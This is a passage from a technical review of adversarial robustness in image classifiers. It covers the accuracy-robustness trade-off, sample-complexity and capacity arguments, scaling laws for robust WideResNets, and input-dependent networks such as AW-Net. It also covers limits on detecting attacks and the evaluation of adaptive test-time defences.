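With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The reason is that some clean inputs look exactly like attacked inputs from the other class. In 5% of clean inputs with the label −1, the strong feature wrongly points to 1 while the weak features point to −1. The same pattern appears in 95% of attacked inputs with the label 1, because their strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The two groups have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Answering 1 misclassifies the 5% of clean inputs but correctly classifies the 95% of attacked ones, which gives the factor of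 19.

This argument applies to any classifier that computes its answer from the input, including a network that adjusts its filters to every picture, so even unlimited training data would not help. The best compromise is to use the strong feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

Standard and adversarial training also produce different weights on this task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, standard training relies on the weak features and gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The data cause this trade-off, although someone who saw only the two sets of weights might blame the linear architecture.

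In linear classifiers on MNIST, standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored the weakest ones. Standard training on only the more informative pixels produced a fairly robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised accuracy on unperturbed images but lowered robustness.

### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes are close enough for accuracy and robustness to conflict. They measured the distance between pictures with different labels by the largest difference in any pixel value. If two pictures are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can't turn both into the same picture. They repeated the measurement after assigning the labels at random.

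| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The distances are for training pictures. When calculating them with the true labels for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicated, mislabelled or very noisy pictures.

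In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 levels in some pixel value, or about 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. A function that assigns each picture the class of the nearest training picture is therefore both accurate and robust on these pictures. After an attack with a budget of 0.031, a picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues proved that such a function exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

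That conclusion is too strong, because a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Two inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, which is 50 times the attacker's budget. A sample from that task would therefore pass the distance test, although no classifier for the task can be both accurate and robust. MNIST and CIFAR-10 also pass the test with random labels, which nobody could predict for new pictures. So the distances show that a function can be accurate and robust on the pictures in the dataset, but they don't show this for new pictures.

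Yang and colleagues also showed that a static network can represent such a function. They trained a WideResNet-40-10, a 40-layer network, with access to the test pictures from CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark. Its clean accuracy on those pictures was 100.00% and its robust accuracy was 99.99%. This isn't a fair test of learning, but it shows that at least one setting of the network's weights is accurate and robust on nearly all of the test pictures. Any limit on this static network must therefore concern generalisation to new pictures.

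### Perturbations that change what a picture shows

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 does seem to create some conflict in the data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. They then showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 perturbed pictures that the network misclassified. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence.

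By this test, 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. A perturbation of 8/255 can change the apparent class of a picture, contrary to the assumption behind the usual budget. The benchmark still uses the original labels, so it counts a classifier as wrong when it agrees with people about such pictures.

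If people classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The same people also misclassified more than one in ten of the unmodified versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attack doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The sample was also small, with only three researchers. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, so most of its errors under attack have another cause.

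### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied how far a robust classifier must depart from the most accurate one when any classifier is allowed. For two classes, the most accurate classifier, called the Bayes classifier, assigns each input to the class that is more probable for that input. The best robust classifier minimises errors under attack, and its decision boundary may differ from the Bayes classifier's.

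In any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the regions that the two rules assign to a class is at most

C × √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and C × ε if it is smooth

The distance is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. The theorem assumes that both classes have continuous probability densities and that the difference between the densities grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. The idea of the proof is that a robust region extending too far beyond the Bayes region could not be the best one, because cutting a small ball out of it would reduce the errors under attack.

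This geometric accuracy differs from accuracy on test pictures. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features of an average input lie 0.03 from the point where the best average-based rule changes its answer. Moving the boundary by less than the attacker's budget of 0.06 could therefore put most of a class on the wrong side. The theorem doesn't cover that task, because the strong feature takes only two values and has no density. The earlier result holds for all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a limit on linear ones.

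The bound is also unlikely to be informative for photographs. For smooth boundaries, C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For images with 3,072 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, the bound is about 96 times another, unspecified constant, whereas pixel values range only from 0 to 1. A version for finite training sets requires more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, a number with over 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10. The theorem is a reason to think that very flexible classifiers can avoid some trade-offs, but it doesn't estimate the accuracy that a network could reach on CIFAR-10.

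### Why robust learning can need more examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, θ and −θ.

For example, let θ have 10,000 entries, each 1 or −1. An input x with label y, also 1 or −1, is y × θ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 4 in every entry. A simple learner averages y × x over its training examples to get the weights w of a linear classifier. The margin on a new example is y × (w·x), and an attacker who can change each entry of x by up to 0.5 can reduce the margin by up to 0.5 × ‖w‖₁.

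| Training examples | Average clean margin | Standard deviation | Most that an attacker can subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,650 | 16,500 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 570 | 5,800 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 400 | 5,000 |

Every row uses the same architecture. With one example, the average clean margin is six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit the noise in all 10,000 entries at once. This lowers the average margin to about −6,500, so almost every attack succeeds. With 16 examples, the noise largely cancels and the classifier is both accurate and robust.

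Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid needing extra examples for robustness on these data. When the noise is proportional to the fourth root of d, a single example is enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires about ε²√d examples, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. With fewer, the expected robust error is close to one half, whatever the network's architecture.

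The type of classifier can affect how many examples robustness requires. In a task where every feature is 1 or −1, linear classifiers need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each input to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes the perturbation. A thresholding layer also reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy on MNIST.

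On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet fitted the training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap of 50 points and reduced it with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES, dropout raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-40-10 under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84.5%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to getting robust classifiers to generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

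Some of the extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Stability depends only on whether the output changes under attack, so a network can learn it from unlabelled pictures. The paper's method improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

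More data doesn't always bring the clean accuracies of robust and standard networks closer together. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two simple data models that extra examples can widen this gap, at least up to a point. Tsipras and colleagues observed something similar in real networks, where adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. The gap therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the architecture.

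### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) attributes the trade-off to overly simple classifiers, not to the data. To show that this is possible, he constructed tasks for which classifiers can be both accurate and robust, but only outside a limited class of functions.

In the simplest task, each of n inputs equals the label with probability 0.51 and the opposite label with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add up the inputs. With 40,000 inputs, the sum averages 800 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can change every input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. No linear classifier is reliably robust here, and those that combine more inputs gain clean accuracy but become easier to attack. Rounding the inputs first removes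 the trade-off.

Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran gave a harder example. Each input contains a string z of zeros and ones and an extra number, ε × g(z), where the label g(z) takes exponentially long to compute from z. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra number, but an attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z. A function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran acknowledges, but a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect.

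These examples come closer to Wei and colleagues' claim than the different weights do, because the limit applies to every classifier in a class. They also resemble the linear classifier that can't be both accurate and robust on three points. But the remedy is a richer set of functions, which a larger static network may provide. Rounding is itself a fixed operation that treats every input the same way.

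### The number of weights needed for a smooth fit

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a more general reason why robust networks may have to be large. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. If the constant is 10, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 1.

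Suppose that a function with p adjustable weights fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise would allow if it had learned only the underlying pattern. It must then have memorised some of the noise. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

√(n × d / p)

A fit with a small Lipschitz constant therefore needs about n × d weights, although about n weights can be enough for a fit that ignores smoothness. The theorem has three assumptions:

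- The function changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs, as happens for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.
- The labels contain some noise that the inputs can't predict.

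The proof works by counting the functions a network can represent. For labels assigned at random, isoperimetry implies that one given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

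CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 pixel values each, so n × d is about 154 million. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, a fourteenth of that. If the formula is taken literally, its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 3.7 times the minimum for a network with 154 million weights.

This calculation is only an illustration. Photographs fill a small part of the space of pixel values, so the relevant dimension is probably far below 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. With 40 dimensions, CIFAR-10 would need only two million weights, and a ResNet-18 would be large enough. CIFAR-10 labels also contain little obvious noise. The theorem limits the fit to the training data and the response to perturbations of a given Euclidean length, whereas the usual benchmark measures accuracy on new pictures when every pixel value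 may change.

Bubeck and Sellke emphasise that their comparisons with real data are speculative. They suggest that robust ImageNet networks may need 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the networks of the time. That estimate assumes an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. If the effective dimension were 40, a figure they also cite, their count of 14 million pictures would imply a requirement of about 0.6 billion weights, and the shortage would largely disappear. However, they warn that such estimates of dimension may not measure the dimension that matters for isoperimetry.

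Later work extends the law but also weakens its practical implications. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for general distributions, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough for a robust fit. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have since proved similar laws for the losses commonly used in classification. The 2026 paper also describes a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows as n^(1/d) for general bounded data. With CIFAR-10's n and d, this expression is about 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts the network.

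The law's lower limit applies to both static and input-dependent networks, provided they satisfy its assumptions. A network that smoothly rescales its filters for each picture is also a function with p weights, including those that compute the scales.

### Wider networks and other architectures

Experiments also suggest that robust classifiers need more capacity. Mądry and colleagues began with a very small MNIST network, with two filters in its first convolution layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its width. The smallest networks learned to classify clean pictures with standard training, but gave every picture the same label after PGD training. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial pictures fell. Bubeck and Sellke read from the published graph that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million.

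A second comparison on MNIST shows that a larger network can remove a loss of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with a budget of 0.1, one with two convolution layers and the other with four. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, standard | 99.20% | 59.83% |
| Smaller, TRADES | 97.54% | 93.68% |
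| Larger, standard | 99.51% | 86.01% |
| Larger, TRADES | 99.59% | 98.73% |

With this strong setting of TRADES, the smaller network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy, while the larger one lost none. These are single runs, and the smaller network lost much less with a weaker setting. But both networks are static, so fixed filters alone don't make a large trade-off unavoidable on MNIST.

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, looked for signs of limited capacity inside WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the same pictures through a network and compared the outputs of different layers with a similarity score called CKA. If the rows of X and Y contain two layers' outputs for each picture, with the average subtracted from every column, then

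CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The score is 1 if the two sets of outputs differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

In standard networks, layers formed blocks, and outputs were similar only within a block. In robust networks, even distant layers had similar outputs, so the layers were less specialised. Raising the training budget strengthened this pattern, and narrowing the network had a similar effect. Cianfarani and colleagues infer that a larger budget makes the task harder, which leaves the same network with less capacity relative to the task. This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's suggestion that robust networks have fewer idle slices.

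Widening a robust network tenfold did not bring back the pattern of a standard network, so capacity doesn't fully explain the difference. Similar layers don't necessarily mean low accuracy, and the experiment can't show how accurate or robust a network of a given width could be with other weights.

Architecture matters even among networks of roughly similar size. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built NAS-RobBench-201, a collection of 6,466 small architectures. They adversarially trained each one on three datasets with three random seeds, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. Each architecture repeats a block with six connections, and each connection is one of five static operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy or nothing.

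On CIFAR-10, ranking the architectures by clean accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy under PGD, with a rank correlation of 0.985 (1 means identical rankings). A search for the best clean accuracy found architectures that averaged 79.6% clean and 47.8% robust accuracy. The most robust architecture in the collection had 79.4% and 48.2%. Choosing an architecture for one kind of accuracy therefore barely reduces the other.

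The correlation partly reflects the many weak architectures in the collection, since a block with few convolutions does badly at everything. The rankings agree less closely among the best architectures. All the networks also had the same kind of adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't measure how much clean accuracy each one lost because of it.

Wu and colleagues also compared their results with earlier results for the same architectures after standard training. The rankings by clean accuracy correlated at 0.977, but the rankings by accuracy under PGD correlated at only 0.382. Robustness after standard training is therefore a poor guide to how robust an architecture can become.

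### Larger static networks and generated pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data together. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million pictures from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. For perfect imitations, their main formula for the test loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results, with extra terms for imperfect imitations. The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls with more data, and E remains however large the network and dataset become.

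According to the fitted formula, network size and data should increase at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, for example, the network should have about nine times as many weights and be trained on about 11 times as many pictures. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. The previous record on AutoAttack for this type of network was 70.69%, from a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights. With the same amount of training computation but more data, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, and its clean accuracy was 93.11%.

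Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, including repeats. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time was about 71%. These static networks have clean accuracy close to that of a ResNet-18 with standard training, although the best standard networks reach almost 100%.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the estimate for humans. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Their prediction extends far beyond the networks they trained, so the exact level is uncertain. They expect better training methods and architectures to help more than size alone.

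The effects of size and architecture are harder to separate on ImageNet. The adversarially trained Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had about 12 points more clean accuracy and 20 points more robust accuracy than the Generalist ResNet-50. The Swin Transformer has fixed weights, but its attention mechanism combines patches in proportions that depend on the picture, so it is not strictly static. It also started from a pre-trained network. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from attention, size or pre-training.

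### A better network or better weights for the same network

The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that some other static network is more accurate and more robust than a given one. They also support the separate claim that the given network could do better on both measures with different weights.

Generalist's gains with ResNet-18 support the second claim, because only the training method changed. The two WideResNets of Bartoldson and colleagues support only the first claim, because their architecture and training data also differ. Their results show that static networks as a group can do much better, which is evidence against a general limit on fixed filters at the accuracies of a ResNet-18. But they don't show whether ResNet-18 is already close to its own limit. If size helps, smaller networks may well have lower limits, as in Nakkiran's examples.

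By the fitted formula's rough estimate, the loss of a network of size N can't fall below A/N^α + E, even with unlimited data. This limit depends on the training method as well as the architecture, so a better method might lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula only to static WideResNets, so the limit for input-dependent networks is unknown.

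## Networks that change their filters for each input

Wei and colleagues conclude that a network should use different weights for clean and attacked pictures. Their AW-Net (Adversarial Weight-Varied Network) classifies each picture as clean or attacked and rescales its filters accordingly. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was about three points higher than that of a static network of similar size, but its robust accuracy was about two points lower. In their tests, rescaling the filters alone made the network worse, and most of AW-Net's benefit appeared only when it could also switch between two sets of batch normalisation.

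### Rescaled filters and mixed batch normalisation

AW-Net has two parts, each based on a ResNet-18. The main network classifies the picture. The other part, the router, examines the same picture and adjusts the main network. It first turns the picture into a list of features, ψ. From these it computes P, the probability that the picture is clean, and one factor for every filter. The factors for layer j are

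ω_j = ( tanh(W_j × ψ) + 1 )^β

W_j is a learned matrix, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and Wei and colleagues set β to 3. Each factor therefore lies between 0 and 8. If tanh returns 0, the factor is 1 and the filter doesn't change. If tanh returns 0.5, all the filter's weights are multiplied by about 3.4, and if it returns −0.5, they are divided by 8. Wei and colleagues expect the filters to vary less for attacked pictures than for clean ones, and their histograms show this pattern.

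One factor multiplies the whole filter, so the router can't change the filter's pattern. Because convolution is linear, rescaling a filter K is also the same as rescaling its output channel:

(ω × K) ∗ input = ω × (K ∗ input)

AW-Net also has two sets of batch normalisation. In training, clean pictures pass through one set and attacked pictures through the other. At test time nobody tells the network which kind of picture it has received, so it mixes the two results:

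output = P × BN_clean(z) + (1 − P) × BN_adv(z)

Using separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked pictures partly cancels the router's rescaling of filters. Suppose the router doubles a filter for every clean picture and halves it for every attacked one. Each set of batch normalisation is trained on only one kind of picture, so it divides out the factor those pictures share. The doubling and halving then have no effect when the router's prediction is certain. Rescaling can still matter when the factors differ among pictures of the same kind, or when the prediction is uncertain.

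### Training with two teachers

Wei and colleagues train both parts together with MTARD, using a standard network as the clean teacher and a robust network as the adversarial one. The loss is

L_total = L_type + α₁ × τ² × KL(S(x′), T_adv(x′)) + α₂ × τ² × KL(S(x), T_clean(x))

Here x is a clean picture, x′ its attacked version, S the output of AW-Net and T the output of a teacher. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and L_type penalises the router for confusing clean and attacked pictures. The temperature τ softens the outputs before the comparison. It is 5 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on CIFAR-10, where it has no effect. The training program adjusts α₁ and α₂. Wei and colleagues also used MTARD to train the static networks in their main comparison, so a better training method does not explain AW-Net's lead there.

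### Accuracy at similar size

Wei and colleagues rank networks by the unweighted average of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They measure robust accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 20.3 million | 90.30% | 43.39% | 66.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.6 million | 90.22% | 44.70% | 67.46% |
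| WideResNet-34-8 | 29.5 million | 90.14% | 46.63% | 68.39% |
| AW-Net | 26.3 million | 93.08% | 44.56% | 68.82% |

AW-Net's average of clean and robust accuracy is 0.43 points higher than WideResNet-34-8's. This average weights the two equally, and WideResNet-34-8 would lead if robust accuracy made up more than about 59% of the score. Wei and colleagues also chose each network's best checkpoint by this average and don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the lead could be due to chance. AW-Net's gain in clean accuracy is larger.

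The pattern is the same on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, AW-Net had 73.98% clean and 17.48% robust accuracy, compared with 69.59% and 20.03% for ResNet-50. On Tiny ImageNet, it had 63.32% and 8.61%, compared with 61.08% and 10.29%. On both datasets, AW-Net had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, and its average of the two was slightly higher.

Static networks trained in other ways do as well as AW-Net or better. In the same paper, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with HAT, a method that aims to preserve clean accuracy, averaged 68.94%, though it has 46.1 million weights. The WideResNet-32-10 trained with Generalist is also larger than AW-Net and averaged 71.97%. The ResNet-18 trained with Generalist was 1.5 points more robust than AW-Net, with fewer than half the weights. The best large static network, trained on generated images, beats AW-Net on both measures.

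### Which part of AW-Net helps

Wei and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter, comparing three versions of AW-Net with a plain ResNet-18. The scores are again averages of clean and robust accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss.

| Version | Average under PGD | Average under Carlini–Wagner |
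|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 70.48% | 67.97% |
| Rescaled filters only | 68.03% | 66.05% |
| Rescaled filters, two sets of batch normalisation in training, only the adversarial set in testing | 67.42% | 65.25% |
| Full AW-Net, with both sets mixed in testing | 72.73% | 70.45% |

Rescaling the filters alone lowered the score by about two points. The score exceeded the plain network's only when the router could also choose between the two sets of batch normalisation. If using the same filter weights for every input were what limited the plain network, rescaling alone should have helped at least a little.

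The study does not test the most informative version, which would have both sets of batch normalisation and the router but no rescaled filters. If that version also reached about 72.7%, the rescaling would be unnecessary. The full AW-Net also has more than twice as many weights as the plain ResNet-18, which complicates the comparison.

However, switching batch normalisation sets effectively rescales every filter and changes its offset, so the ablation doesn't rule out that some rescaling helps. But neither mechanism changes the patterns inside the filters, so one network can have a clean mode and a robust mode without the differences in slice patterns that Gavrikov and Keuper measured.

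### One set of filters with two modes

An earlier experiment on ImageNet supports this directly. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on clean and attacked pictures, with separate batch normalisation for each kind but all convolutional filters shared. They borrowed the idea from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which added a second set of batch normalisation layers so that attacked pictures wouldn't distort the statistics for clean ones.

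| Training of ResNet-152 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 78.9% | – |
| Attacked pictures only | – | 39.2% |
| Both, one set of batch normalisation | – | 20.9% |
| Both, two sets, clean set in use | 79.3% | – |
| Both, two sets, adversarial set in use | – | 38.3% |

The same filters came within a point of the specialised network on each task. The attack allowed changes of up to 16 levels and ran for 2,000 steps, but it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. The robust accuracies therefore can't be compared with those from the usual tests.

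*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* found that separate statistics mattered little. A ResNet-50 could use the same means and standard deviations for clean and attacked pictures, provided that each kind had its own learned multipliers and offsets. The transformer ViT-B16 needed an even smaller change, a separate classification token for each kind of picture. This token is a list of 768 numbers that the network processes along with the image patches, so the second one added 768 weights to about 86 million. With the clean token, the network had 83.56% clean accuracy on ImageNet, nearly a point more than with standard training. With the adversarial token, it had 49.87% robust accuracy at 4/255, close to the result of ordinary adversarial training.

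When the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B16 each used the same weights for both tasks, training on the same mixture of losses left them with almost no robustness. This is the best support here for the idea that the two tasks interfere with each other. But the result depends on the training method and the task. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on an equal mixture of the two losses kept about 40% robust accuracy.

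In all these experiments, someone has to choose the mode. The high clean accuracy and the high robust accuracy come from different modes, not from a single classifier. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also objects that no oracle is available at test time to identify whether a picture is clean or attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by using separate batch normalisation only in training. The finished network uses the adversarial set for every picture, so it is static again. In AW-Net, the router chooses the mode.

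### Two networks with mixed outputs

If AW-Net's performance comes mostly from its router, the router should also work with two ordinary networks. Wei and colleagues tested this with a detector, built like AW-Net's router, that sent each picture to either a standard MobileNet-v2 or a robust ResNet-18. This system had 93.30% clean accuracy and 50.11% accuracy under PGD, an average of 71.71%, compared with an average of 72.73% for AW-Net. They see no significant difference between the two results. Varying the weights filter by filter therefore added little over choosing between two networks with fixed filters.

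A system can also combine two networks without choosing. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) averages the probabilities that a standard and a robust network assign to each label, in a fixed ratio:

p_mixed = (1 − α) × p_standard + α × p_robust

Mixing a robust network with a standard one works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. For example, the robust network might have a weight of α = 0.6. On an attacked picture, it might score the correct label 0.85 and a wrong one 0.05, while the standard network scores the wrong label 1. The mixture still scores the correct label higher, by 0.51 to 0.43. On a clean picture, the robust network might score a wrong label slightly higher than the correct one, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the standard network scores the correct label 0.95 and the wrong one 0.02, the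 mixture scores the correct label higher, by 0.59 to 0.28.

More generally, the standard network can't overturn a correct answer if the robust network's lead for that answer exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 in the example. If both networks have fixed filters, the mixture also has fixed filters, so it is a working version of the static network with a standard part and a robust part side by side.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, use a third network, the mixing network, to set α for each picture. On CIFAR-100 they reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack. When they submitted the system to RobustBench, its robust accuracy was the second highest listed, and its clean accuracy was about ten points above that of every listed network. The standard network can be pre-trained on large datasets,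 which explains part of the gain and makes a comparison with AW-Net unfair. Bai and colleagues based the mixing network on an attack detector and trained it on attacks, including a version of AutoAttack adapted to their system. They say it is robust against the kinds of attack it saw in training, which is a narrower claim than robustness against every perturbation within the budget.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

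AW-Net's router appears to detect ordinary attacks almost perfectly. Wei and colleagues measured an AUC of 99.93% for PGD and 99.89% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, where AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. But an attacker who knows about the router can try to mislead it too, and Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that any current router could resist.

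Tramèr considers a detector that returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust for a picture x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, returns the correct label or rejects. From such a detector he builds an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the incoming picture. If it returns a label, return that label.
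2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the incoming one for a picture that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search always finds a picture, because x itself lies within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly, and the classifier is therefore right.

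The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier needs no training data beyond the detector's. Since data rather than computing time seems to limit robust classifiers, Tramèr argues that a claim of robust detection at 8/255 should be as surprising as the same accuracy for robust classification at 4/255. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for perturbations of length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that took no account of the detector.

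The same test applies to AW-Net's router, because a reliable router could serve as a detector by rejecting every picture that it considers attacked. An AUC doesn't determine error rates, but if the router wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures and missed 1% of attacked ones, a detector with 93% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of about 91% at 8/255. The slow classifier would then have the same robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best classifier without extra data in Tramèr's comparison had about 79%. The router would more likely fail against attacks designed to mislead it.

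The construction also carries limits over from classifiers to detectors. On the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where no classifier can be both accurate and robust, no detector can be both at twice the budget. (Tramèr's paper prints half the budget at this point, but his theorem implies twice.)

### Testing defences that adapt to the input

Wei and colleagues tested AW-Net with an adapted attack, which added their joint training loss to the attack's objective. AW-Net's accuracy under this attack was 54.07% on CIFAR-10 and 27.93% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.37% and 27.51% under ordinary PGD. The adapted attack was weaker than PGD on both datasets, so the results are little evidence of how AW-Net would perform against a well-designed one. Wei and colleagues nonetheless take the similar numbers as evidence of robustness.

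Another reason for caution is that AW-Net's accuracy fell from 77.38% under a one-step attack to 50.93% under PGD, a drop of 26 points, compared with 11 for WideResNet-34-8. The gradient at the original picture is evidently a poor guide to AW-Net's weaknesses, so gradient-based attacks may need more effort to find them. AW-Net's 44.56% accuracy under AutoAttack is more credible because AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, but AutoAttack's creators designed it for static networks.

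Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine other adaptive defences, which adjust the picture or the network while classifying, mostly by running an optimisation for each picture. They designed a suitable attack for each defence and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in every case. None of the defences clearly improved on static networks.

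One defence's accuracy fell from a published 69.71% to 33.7% in the new test. Another, built on an already robust network, fell from 57.76% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the robust network alone. Four of the nine defences weakened the network they were meant to protect. The defences also needed between 2 and 518 times as much computation per picture.

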